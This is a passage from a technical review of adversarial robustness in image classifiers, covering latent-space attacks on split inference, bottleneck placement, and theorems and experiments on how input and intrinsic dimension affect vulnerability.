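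The Euclidean budget is also biased in favor of smaller representations. Zhang and colleagues define ε for these attacks as a mean squared change per coordinate, so the total length of the perturbation is at most √(ε·t) for a Z with t coordinates. The 12-channel bottleneck has 21.33 times fewer coordinates, which makes the maximum length 4.6 times shorter and could explain some of its robustness. The 3-channel bottleneck halves the maximum length again, but the network was still easier to attack.

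Kumari and colleagues avoid the arbitrary scale by basing the latent budget on how far attacks on the image move the latent vector. If the encoder's output becomes 100 times larger, so does the budget. With this budget, the part of an adversarially trained network after the cut was usually less robust than the whole network, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Robustness generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last layers. However, this budget probably favours the latent attacker, for the reason given earlier.

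The appropriate budget depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker can change only the image, the only reachable latent vectors are those the encoder produces from images within the pixel budget, and a latent attack restricted to them is equivalent to an image attack. An attacker who controls the link can replace Z with the representation of a different picture, so a latent attack without a budget always succeeds unless the server detects the substitution.

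Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with an outlier detector, which flags latent vectors in unusually sparse regions. They used the ResNet-152 with a bottleneck, trained the detector on clean vectors from five ImageNet classes, and repeated the test 100 times.

| Latent vectors | Classifier accuracy | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.95% | 8.65% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.45% | 0.07% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 1 | 20.78% | 100% |

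They present this as a reason to study small perturbations, but it is also strong evidence against latent robustness. PGD reduced accuracy almost to zero with the same network and numerical budget as the ten-attack comparison, and the detector flagged the attacked vectors less often than clean ones. An image attack cannot lower accuracy much below 0.45%. If PGD performed similarly in the main comparison, most of the 57% average difference must come from weaker attacks.

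### The depth of the cut

In a corollary, Zhang and colleagues extend Theorem 2 from the image to any earlier layer. The corollary states that, at equal information distortion, attacking a deeper layer does no more harm than attacking a shallower one. The proof has the same problem, because it does not count the label information that the attacker destroys in the shallower layer.

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, found the opposite pattern with a different attack. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the original image. After collecting latent vectors from the link, the attacker trains a variational autoencoder on them, which compresses each vector h to a code c and can turn codes back into realistic vectors. To attack, the attacker mixes the code of the intercepted vector with a randomly drawn target code,

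c_new = (1 − ν)·c + ν·c_target,

and sends the decoded result to the server. A larger ν, between 0 and 1, means a stronger attack.

In AlexNet and VGG19, two image classifiers, splitting the network at a deeper layer made the attack much more successful and the wrong predictions more confident. MobileNet, a network designed for phones, was easy to fool wherever it was split. Yousefi and Debroy explain that the richer semantic structure of deeper layers makes it easier for the autoencoder to produce convincing fakes. Zhang and colleagues had argued that richer semantic information should make tampering in latent space easier to detect.

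This result refutes the practical advice that a deeper cut is always safer, and this attacker is arguably more realistic than one who has the head's gradients. It does not refute the corollary, because the attack is not limited to small perturbations and the comparison does not hold information distortion equal. At high ν, the attacker nearly replaces one image's representation with another's.

Yousefi and Debroy also show that the effect of random noise on Z is a poor guide to the effect of an attack. They added bursts of interference to the latent vectors of VGG19 at layer 20, and their "severe" setting, which affected 30% of the samples, lowered accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. The same kind of interference affects a detector more. One detector flagged 0.4% of unattacked vectors on a clean link and 30.1% on a noisy one. To avoid that many false alarms, a server would have to tolerate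 larger changes to Z.

### Shallow and deep bottlenecks

The position of a bottleneck also matters when the attacker changes only the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) compares two positions in ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The shallow version replaces about the first 1% of the network's parameters with a variational autoencoder small enough for a phone, and trains it to reproduce the early features of an existing network. The deep version places a VIB-style bottleneck just before the last layer and trains the whole network to predict the label.

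The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a variant of it that tends to change few pixels (EAD), and one that makes large changes to the most influential pixels (JSMA). The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged here over the three networks and four attacks, and the number of bits per image pixel in the compressed representation. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and all 1,000 classes kept.

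| Dataset | Loss, no bottleneck | Loss, shallow | Loss, deep | Bits per pixel, shallow | Bits per pixel, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 20.1 | 16.5 | 0.568 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 85.5 | 25.1 | 20.5 | 0.432 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet64 | 36.2 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 1.267 | 0.012 |

The deep bottleneck lost less accuracy than the shallow one in 35 of the 36 combinations of dataset, network and attack. Furutanpey and colleagues argue that a longer path gives the network more chances to filter out details irrelevant to the label, including the perturbation. They do not attribute the difference to extra label information. On ImageNet64, the deep bottleneck keeps about 47 bits per image and the shallow one about 5,200, while identifying one of 1,000 classes takes 10 bits. If depth does make the network more robust, this supports the case for compression rather than premise 1.

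They report that the gap between the two positions widens for harder tasks. The averages hardly support this in percentage points, since the gap is 3.6 on CIFAR-10, 4.6 on SVHN and 3.8 on ImageNet64. The claim holds better in relative terms, because the deep bottleneck reduces the loss by 18% on the two easier datasets and by 27% on ImageNet64. The largest differences on ImageNet64 are in the largest network, a 101-layer ResNet, which lost 10.0 points under JSMA with the shallow bottleneck and 1.5 with the deep one.

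*Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks* (Szabó, 2024), a related TU Wien thesis by one of the co-authors, reports much more mixed results. It tests the same three networks against the same four attacks on five datasets, including Felidae, a small set of cat photographs. This gives 12 comparisons per dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Deep bottleneck lost less | Shallow bottleneck lost less |
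|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| SVHN | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Felidae | 7 | 4 | 7 (1 tie) |
| ImageNet64 | 1,000 | 11 | 1 |

The deep bottleneck has a clear advantage only on ImageNet64, which fits the idea that depth helps on hard tasks but not the broader claim that deep bottlenecks are more robust. Some of the thesis's figures also differ considerably from the paper's. Under the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the 50-layer ResNet with a shallow bottleneck lost 42.9 points in the paper and 24.7 in the thesis.

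According to the thesis, Szabó generated all four kinds of adversarial image against the ordinary ResNets only, then showed the same images to the networks with bottlenecks. The attack was therefore white-box only for the ordinary ResNets, because the other networks were tested on images designed to fool a different network. Several of the paper's figures match the thesis almost exactly, so the paper probably used at least some of the same images.

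This difference alone could explain much of the apparent protection. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that pushes an image across one network's decision boundary, and a slightly different network may have its boundary elsewhere. In the paper's CIFAR-10 results, that attack lowered the bottlenecked networks' accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, while the cruder one-step attack lowered it by 32 to 49. Measuring each bottlenecked network's robustness would require a white-box attack on that network, and the re-evaluation of VIB by Korshunova and colleagues gives little reason to expect such large gains to remain under one.

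One further attack did target the bottleneck, changing an MNIST image so that its latent representation resembles that of another image, a handwritten "1". Of the 10,000 digits in the test set, 1,135 are actually 1s.

| Network | Accuracy, no bottleneck | Accuracy, deep bottleneck | Classified as "1", no bottleneck | Classified as "1", deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.6% | 52.3% | 927 | 1,802 |
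| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 72.7% | 879 | 1,126 |
| ResNet-101 | 33.2% | 34.7% | 448 | 1,641 |

The 18-layer network with a bottleneck must have classified at least 667 other digits as ones. Furutanpey and colleagues conclude that generative components, which compress and reconstruct data, give an attacker additional targets. The evidence is weaker for the 50-layer network, which predicted "1" 1,126 times, fewer than the number of images that actually show a 1. This time the comparison is also biased against the bottleneck, because the attack targets a layer that the ordinary networks do not have. Szabó could not get usable results from this attack on shallow bottlenecks, so the results do not show which bottleneck position is safer.

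## Theory linking dimension to adversarial vulnerability

The experiments on split networks could not isolate the effect of dimension, which should matter by itself according to premise 3. Several theorems link dimension to vulnerability, but they concern different dimensions and rest on different assumptions about the classifier or the data.

### Adding up many small changes

In the linear argument behind premise 3, an attacker moves each of a neuron's d inputs by ε in the worst direction. If the weights are w₁ to w_d, the neuron's score changes by

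ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average size of a weight is fixed, which makes the change in the score grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that weights normally shrink as a neuron gets more inputs. Training usually starts from random weights with a variance of about 1/d, to keep the outputs of successive layers at a similar size. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, the d absolute weights add up to about √d, and an attack that changes each input by ε moves the score by about ε√d.

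Random noise of the same size moves the score by only about ε, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An adversarial perturbation therefore moves the score about √d times as much as random noise does.

| Input | d | √d | Change in score at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale (MNIST) | 784 | 28 | 0.9 |
| 32 × 32 colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 55 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224 colour (common for ImageNet) | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 |

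With pixel values between 0 and 1, the score of an unperturbed image is typically no larger than about 1 for any d. On the largest images, the attack changes the score by much more than this.

This growth depends on how the perturbation budget scales with the dimension d. Changing each of d coordinates by ε produces a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the Euclidean budget grow at that rate so that the change per pixel stays equally visible. If the Euclidean budget is fixed instead, the score can change by at most the budget times the length of the weight vector. That length is about 1 at any d, so the dimension effect disappears.

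### Random networks and gradient penalties

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same √d growth holds for whole ReLU networks at the start of training. Their theorem concerns the gradient of the loss, so it covers small perturbations. It assumes that the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, that weights in different layers are independent, and that each ReLU zeroes half of its inputs regardless of the weights. For convolutional networks, every pixel must also connect to the output through the same pattern of paths, which is nearly true away from the image's edges. The theorem does not cover residual networks.

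In the proof, a wider network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but each path has smaller weights, and the two effects cancel. The typical size of the gradient therefore depends on the input dimension and not on the number or width of the hidden layers. This counts against premise 3, because at the start of training a network with a narrow hidden layer should on average be just as sensitive to its pixels as one with a wide layer.

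If an attacker instead changes Z directly, the √d argument applies to the dimension of Z, because Z is the input to the classifier head. The same ε per coordinate should then move the head's scores less when Z has fewer coordinates, provided that their scale stays the same.

Once training changes the weights, the theorem no longer applies. Larger images also do not necessarily make a network more sensitive. For example, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels enlarges a picture, but a network can first average each block. A change of at most ε per pixel then shifts each average by at most ε, so the enlarged picture is no easier to attack than the original.

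Simon-Gabriel and colleagues test whether training can find such a solution when the loss penalises large gradients:

loss + (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓ loss‖.

They prove that, for small ε, this is equivalent to training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, vulnerability still grew as √d after ordinary training. Stronger adversarial training flattened this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then. Common training methods thus produce √d growth by default, but regularisation can weaken it.

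### Concentration of measure

Other theorems start from the geometry of the input space and apply to every classifier, whatever its weights. An image with d pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in a d-dimensional cube. Suppose a classifier splits the cube in half according to whether the first pixel is above or below ½. Every image is within 0.5 of the boundary, which is close by comparison with the distance between two random points, about 11.4 in a 784-dimensional cube.

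Concentration of measure is the general form of this effect. In a high-dimensional cube, most points in any region with less than half the volume lie near the region's edge, whatever its shape. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use it to bound the robustness of all classifiers. Let U be the peak density of a class, meaning the highest probability per unit of volume anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and any other class has a larger U. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class, a random image from it is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of ε, with a probability of at least

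1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published theorem has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this misprint using the proof.

The proof starts with the part of the cube where the classifier outputs some other label. This part fills at least half of the cube, and expanding it by ε in every direction covers all but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume. Only images in the uncovered region are safe, and the probability that an image from the class falls there is at most U times that fraction.

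To compare images of different sizes, let γ be the mean squared change per pixel value, so that ε² = dγ. With γ = 0.001, the typical change is about 0.032, close to the usual 8/255.

- At d = 784, ε is about 0.89 and the subtracted term is about 0.015U.
- At d = 3,072, ε is about 1.75 and the subtracted term is about 0.000006U.

With U = 1, at least 98.5% of the images in the class would be misclassified or vulnerable at the smaller size, and more than 99.999% at the larger one.

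The result is much weaker for the max norm. The formula stays the same, with ε now the largest change to any pixel value. At ε = 8/255 the subtracted term is about 5U, so the lower bound is below zero even for U = 1 and gives no information. A better proof could not fix this in general, because with the split at ½, an attacker who can change each pixel value by 0.031 can push only about 6% of the images across the boundary, at any d. The Euclidean attacker succeeds by putting the whole allowed change into the first pixel.

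### How localised classes empty the bound

The peak density U can grow exponentially with d, even if a class is only slightly concentrated. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube, in which each pixel uses 99% of its range. Its density is 1/0.99ᵈ, or about 2,600 at d = 784. The subtracted term is then about 40, so the bound gives no information. For the larger image, with d = 3,072, the bound looked almost certain, but the density is now about 2.6 × 10¹³ and the bound is even further from useful. With γ = 0.001, the bound gets stronger with dimension only if U grows by less than about 0.3% for each added dimension.

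Real image classes are far more localised than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class's images, aligning it with the directions in which the class varies most, and calculated its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average volume was about exp(−0.80d), where d is the number of dimensions. This implies a peak density of at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, compared with a multiplier of 0.000006. At 96 × 96 pixels, the average volume was about exp(−2.91d).

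These figures are rough. The box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, so the researchers used flips, rotations, crops and other edits to turn a few hundred images per class into at least 30,000. But the exponent would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.003 for the bound to become strong again at γ = 0.001, and an error that large is unlikely.

A class can be vulnerable even when the bound is empty. For example, if two classes fill the two halves of the slightly smaller cube, every image is within 0.5 of the boundary. Vulnerability also depends on how far apart the classes are, and the box measurements give little information about that. At 96 × 96 pixels, a box around the entire seed dataset had an exponent of 2.31, so most of the localisation was common to all the classes.

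Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier on d-dimensional data can be robust to Euclidean perturbations of size ε only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set with a volume of at most C·exp(−εd). Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The safe images are those farther than ε from the region's boundary, and in high dimensions almost all the volume is within ε of the boundary. For example, removing an outer layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions leaves about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume.

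The theorem that guarantees robustness requires separation as well as localisation, because two localised classes could occupy the same tiny set. Each class must have most of its probability in its own set, with little of it within 2ε of any other class's set. A robust classifier then assigns a class's label to everything within ε of that class's set.

Pal and colleagues give an example on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. One class lies within distance 0.1 of a chosen point, with a density that becomes infinite at that point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The infinite density makes Shafahi and colleagues' bound for spheres vacuous. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 separates the classes, and an attacker who can move each point by 0.01 along the surface can change the predicted label of only a tenth of the first class, whatever the dimension.

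They infer that natural images are probably localised, since people recognise them robustly. However, the theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists, not how to train one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation condition generally intractable to check on real images. In their own tests, attacks became easier at higher resolution even though the classes became more localised. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

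### Higher resolution without a lower limit

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that dimension is not the main cause of vulnerability. They imagine a "big MNIST" in which each pixel becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, and prove that the best achievable robustness is the same as for ordinary MNIST. The Euclidean norms of the image and of the perturbation needed to fool every classifier both grow by a factor of b, so the mean squared change per pixel stays the same. In their bound, U rises exactly as fast as the exponential term falls.

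By the same theorem, shrinking a 56 × 56 image of this kind back to 28 × 28 divides the input dimension by four but does not change the limit on robustness. Shrinking could help only by making a robust classifier easier to train.

Shafahi and colleagues write that robustness could improve if an autoencoder or image compression can reduce the dimension of the data without raising U much or losing accuracy. They regard keeping the accuracy as the stronger of these two assumptions. This argument is the closest their paper comes to premise 3, and it depends on how the classes are distributed after the reduction.

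### Data generated from a latent space

A theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, does concern a latent dimension. They assume that a generator produces every image from a latent vector of m independent, normally distributed numbers. The generator is smooth, stretching distances by at most a factor of L. If no predicted class covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label an attacker can change with a perturbation of length η is at least

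1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, this is about 83%. The latent dimension m determines whether 2L is small compared with an image's length, although m does not appear in the formula. If images have the same average length as their latent vectors, about √m, and L = 1, then a perturbation of length 2 is about 20% of an image's length when m = 100 and 2% when m = 10,000.

The theorem therefore supports the idea that a low-dimensional latent space can be safer, but only for the latent space of the process that generates the images. The bound holds for any classifier, including one with a narrow bottleneck, and no choice of encoder changes m. A robust classifier is still possible if the images come from a low-dimensional source or if the generator is not smooth.

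Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for two real generators with 100-dimensional latent spaces and compared it with attacks on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, the limit implies that at least a quarter of the images have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's length. For a quarter of the images, attacks found one within 0.2% of that length on an adversarially trained network and within 0.02% on an ordinary version of the same network. The geometric limit is 50 to 500 times larger than the perturbations that worked, so it explains little of these networks' vulnerability. Part of the difference may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness.

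### Local intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension can also be measured around a single point. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance r of it. The local intrinsic dimension is the limit of

r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r approaches zero. This is roughly the percentage by which the number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by 1%. Points spread evenly over a flat sheet have a local intrinsic dimension of 2, even if the sheet lies in a space with thousands of coordinates.

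Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, study a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data. The attacker picks a target point of another class, which is the input's k-th nearest neighbour, and moves the input towards it in a straight line. With enough data, the target becomes the expected nearest neighbour once the attacker has covered slightly more than a fraction

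1 − (2k)^(−2/ℓ)

of the distance, where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension and the fraction is below one half. For the tenth-nearest neighbour, this is 45% of the distance at ℓ = 10, 11% at ℓ = 50 and 6% at ℓ = 100.

When ℓ is high, a small move is enough to change the order of the neighbours because they are at almost equal distances. The radius expected to contain ten points is 10^(1/ℓ) times the radius expected to contain one. That ratio is about 3.2 at ℓ = 2 but only 1.02 at ℓ = 100.

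Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, confirms the trend but corrects a later version of the theorem. An attacker may want to move an item stored in a search system from rank 1,000 to rank 1 for a given query. At ℓ = 30, the formula in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) gives a required move of about 21% of the distance to the query, and the theorem guarantees that any slightly larger move succeeds. Furon derives the full probability distribution of the necessary move, under which a move of exactly this size succeeds only about 37% of the time.

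Furon also measured local intrinsic dimension in latent representations. It was often above 30 for image vectors with 2,048 coordinates from a ResNet-50, and often below 5 for several sets of vectors with about 100 coordinates. These values are far smaller than the number of coordinates, which Furon describes as weakly linked to local intrinsic dimension.

These results apply most directly to defences that compare neighbours in a latent space. The detector in *Deep Latent Defence* compresses MNIST images to ten coordinates, which normally also limits the local intrinsic dimension to ten. An attacker would then have to cover a larger part of the distance to a neighbour in that space. But if the encoder stretches distances enough, a tiny change in the pixels can still move the latent representation that far.

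### The gap between input and intrinsic dimension

Images have low intrinsic dimension, so they hardly vary in most directions of the input space. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, argue informally that this is why classifiers are fragile. Training data determine a classifier's response only in the directions in which the data vary, so its response in the other directions is more or less arbitrary. There are thousands of these other directions, and some are likely to lead to a nearby decision boundary.

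*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem about the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension. The data consist of clusters that vary in a few directions within a much larger input space. Each cluster has its own small, fixed offset in all the input coordinates. The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on clean data.

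They prove that such a network correctly classifies new data from the same clusters with high probability, but that small perturbations outside the data's own directions can change the network's labels. As the gap grows, the max-norm size of these perturbations shrinks towards zero, while their Euclidean length also falls but levels off.

In a simplified linear version, the first coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and g further coordinates are all +1/√g for the first class and −1/√g for the second. The classifier with the widest margin weights each coordinate by its value in the first class, so a clean input has a score of +2 or −2. An attacker who changes only the g extra coordinates, each by ε, can move the score by ε√g. The predicted label flips once ε exceeds 2/√g, which is 0.2 for g = 100 and 0.02 for g = 10,000. The Euclidean length of the perturbation at this threshold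 is 2 in both cases. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would withstand any max-norm change below 1.

The offsets are essential to the theorem. Haldar and colleagues point out that if the data lay exactly in a flat subspace, a fully trained network would lose its sensitivity to directions outside it. Any remaining sensitivity would come from the initial weights and from stopping training early.

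They estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image datasets using local principal component analysis, maximum likelihood, and a method based on each point's two nearest neighbours.

| Images | Input dimension | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
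| ImageNet dogs and churches, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The methods differ on whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 has the higher intrinsic dimension, but all of them give estimates far below the input dimension. Increasing the number of pixel values 25-fold barely changes these estimates, so nearly all the dimensions added by higher resolution widen the gap between input and intrinsic dimension.

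Haldar and colleagues also ran a simulation with the input dimension fixed at 2,000 and found that a higher intrinsic dimension made the network more robust. Amsaleg and colleagues' theorem seems to imply the opposite, but the two results measure perturbations differently. In the simulation, the cluster centres move further apart as the intrinsic dimension rises, which gives the classifier more room in absolute terms. Amsaleg and colleagues measure the perturbation as a fraction of the distance to a neighbour, so greater distances alone do not increase robustness by their measure.

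### What a narrower hidden layer changes

None of these theorems counts the width of a hidden layer, which is the quantity that a designer changes by adding a bottleneck.

| Result | Dimension it concerns | Main assumption | Effect of a narrower hidden layer on an image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Input dimension | Random initial weights | None on average |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Input dimension | Classes are not too localised | None, since the bound covers every classifier |
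| Pal and colleagues | Input dimension | Classes are localised and far apart | None on whether a robust classifier exists |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Latent dimension of the image generator | The generator is smooth | None, since the bound covers every classifier |
| Amsaleg and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimension | The classifier compares nearest neighbours | Possible if it compares them in that layer |
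| Haldar and colleagues | Input dimension minus intrinsic dimension | A two-layer network trained on clean data | None in the bound, which does not include the width |

Haldar and colleagues' result still suggests that an encoder could help by discarding the directions in which the data do not vary, because perturbations in those directions would then have no effect on Z. This benefit depends on which directions the encoder removes, and the latent dimension does not determine that. In the linear example, an encoder that outputs only the first coordinate removes the right directions. An encoder that outputs the weighted sum of all the coordinates also produces a single number, but a head that uses it is exactly as fragile as the original classifier. The averaged feature B in Tsipras and colleagues' problem was also fragile despite being one-dimensional.

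Removing directions can also bring the classes closer together. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (*It Is All About Data*, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and concluded that high dimension is undesirable, partly because robust training then needs more examples. They add that most of the mathematical results rest on simple artificial distributions, and that it is difficult to lower the dimension without reducing the separation between classes. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti find dimension reduction appealing as a defence but warn that an attacker with full access to both the reduction step and the classifier may still fool the combined system.

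## Experiments on reducing dimension

Like the theorems, the experiments differ in which dimension they concern. Some shrink the images, some pass only a few principal components to the classifier, some restrict the attacker to a few directions, and some narrow a hidden layer.

### Lower image resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the input dimension while keeping the content of the images the same. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, which gives from 12,288 to 480,000 pixel values per image. They used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, each labeled with the generator that produced it.

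The experiments used four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. Each had four versions: one with no defence, one with adversarial training, one that first cleans up every image with JPEG compression, and one that first cleans up every image with a denoiser. Across three datasets and four resolutions, this makes 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

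The attack was a form of PGD with practically no limit on the size of the perturbation. It took small steps until the label changed, and the researchers recorded the mean squared change per pixel value. Their summary figure, MSE₉₀, is the distortion enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it normally classifies correctly. The table gives MSE₉₀ in millionths for the most robust network at each resolution.

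| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

The required distortion fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB between the smallest images and the largest. The trend does not depend on picking the best network, since on Food-30 and ResynthDB the required distortion was lower at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64 for all 32 combinations of architecture and defence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger on ResynthDB because the classifier has to rely on weaker cues.

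By contrast, the total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose for the most robust networks, from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. This length is the square root of the product of the number of pixel values and the mean squared change. The attacker therefore makes a larger total change to a large image, but spreads it over so many pixels that each one changes less. Some networks were easier to fool by both measures. For the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the length fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

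These results fall between two simple cases. If the images were enlarged by duplicating pixels, as in Shafahi and colleagues' "big MNIST", the best achievable robustness per pixel would stay the same, and the Euclidean length of the necessary change would grow 6.25-fold. If the same Euclidean length were always enough, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged-MNIST test inconclusive because the setting was so simple. Duplicating pixels adds no detail, whereas a 400 × 400 photograph contains detail that its 64 × 64 version has lost.

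Concentration bounds do not predict this trend, because the classes became more localised as resolution rose, both in the seed photographs and in the other two datasets. Between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, the average localisation exponent rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open, but the CLIP results offer a clue. CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so its own input dimension stayed the same throughout. On Food-30, the MSE₉₀ of the undefended CLIP classifier still fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths. One possible reason is that enlarging a 64 × 64 image smooths any perturbation, so the attacker cannot produce the fine patterns available in a larger image. Another is that the images contain different amounts of detail.

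Forcing a particular wrong label was only a little harder than causing any error at all. Averaged over the target classes, a targeted attack on Food-30 needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. On VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3. On ResynthDB it fell at first but ended slightly higher than it began, at 3.9.

### Projection onto principal components

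Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a defence that trains a classifier on only an image's coordinates along the first K of these directions. They expected adversarial perturbations to rely on the remaining coordinates, which the classifier never receives.

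Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the defence on MNIST. They trained 26 fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, on between 9 and 784 components. They then ran targeted attacks that took the projection into account. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool. Fooling it took nearly three times the average distortion needed for the network with all 784. Its accuracy was at least about 97%, but networks with fewer components were less accurate.

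However, even the best of these networks was less robust than almost any undefended convolutional network, and an undefended convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5%. A convolutional network cannot take the components directly, because they no longer have the spatial layout of an image. Carlini and Wagner therefore tested a variant that projects the image onto the first K components, converts the result back into an image and gives it to a convolutional network. This variant was no more robust than the same kind of network given the original images.

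A short calculation explains why projection offers so little protection. Let P be the matrix whose K rows are the components. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so PPᵀ is the identity matrix. The latent representation is z = P(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average image. Suppose that a shift of Δz in latent space would change the label. The attacker can add

δ = PᵀΔz

to the image. The latent representation then moves by Pδ = PPᵀΔz = Δz, exactly as intended. The length of the perturbation is the same too:

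‖δ‖² = ΔzᵀPPᵀΔz = ‖Δz‖².

For example, if the only component is (0.6, 0.8), an attacker can move z by 0.5 by changing the two pixels by 0.3 and 0.4, a perturbation of length 0.5. Apart from the limits on pixel values, a Euclidean attacker can therefore reach every point in latent space with an image perturbation of the same length as the change in Z.

The projection blocks only directions outside the subspace, so perturbations in those directions no longer affect z. This helps if the classifier would otherwise have been sensitive to them. The projection does not widen the margins inside the subspace, and a classifier trained on the components may have narrower margins there. Only the fully connected network benefited, probably because it had relied more on the blocked directions than the convolutional network had.

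An attacker with a max-norm budget can move a single component even further, because of the same √d effect as in a linear model. If a component weights all 784 pixels of an MNIST image equally, changing every pixel by ε moves the component by 28ε. Real components weight pixels less evenly, so the movement is smaller, but a latent space with few coordinates can still combine small changes from hundreds of pixels.

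Carlini and Wagner also explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial images differ from natural ones mainly in the later components. This is true on MNIST, where the border pixels are almost always zero and the last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack changes the border pixels slightly, which makes it easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. Even on MNIST, they could create adversarial examples that changed only the early components, so an attack can fool a network without using the later ones.

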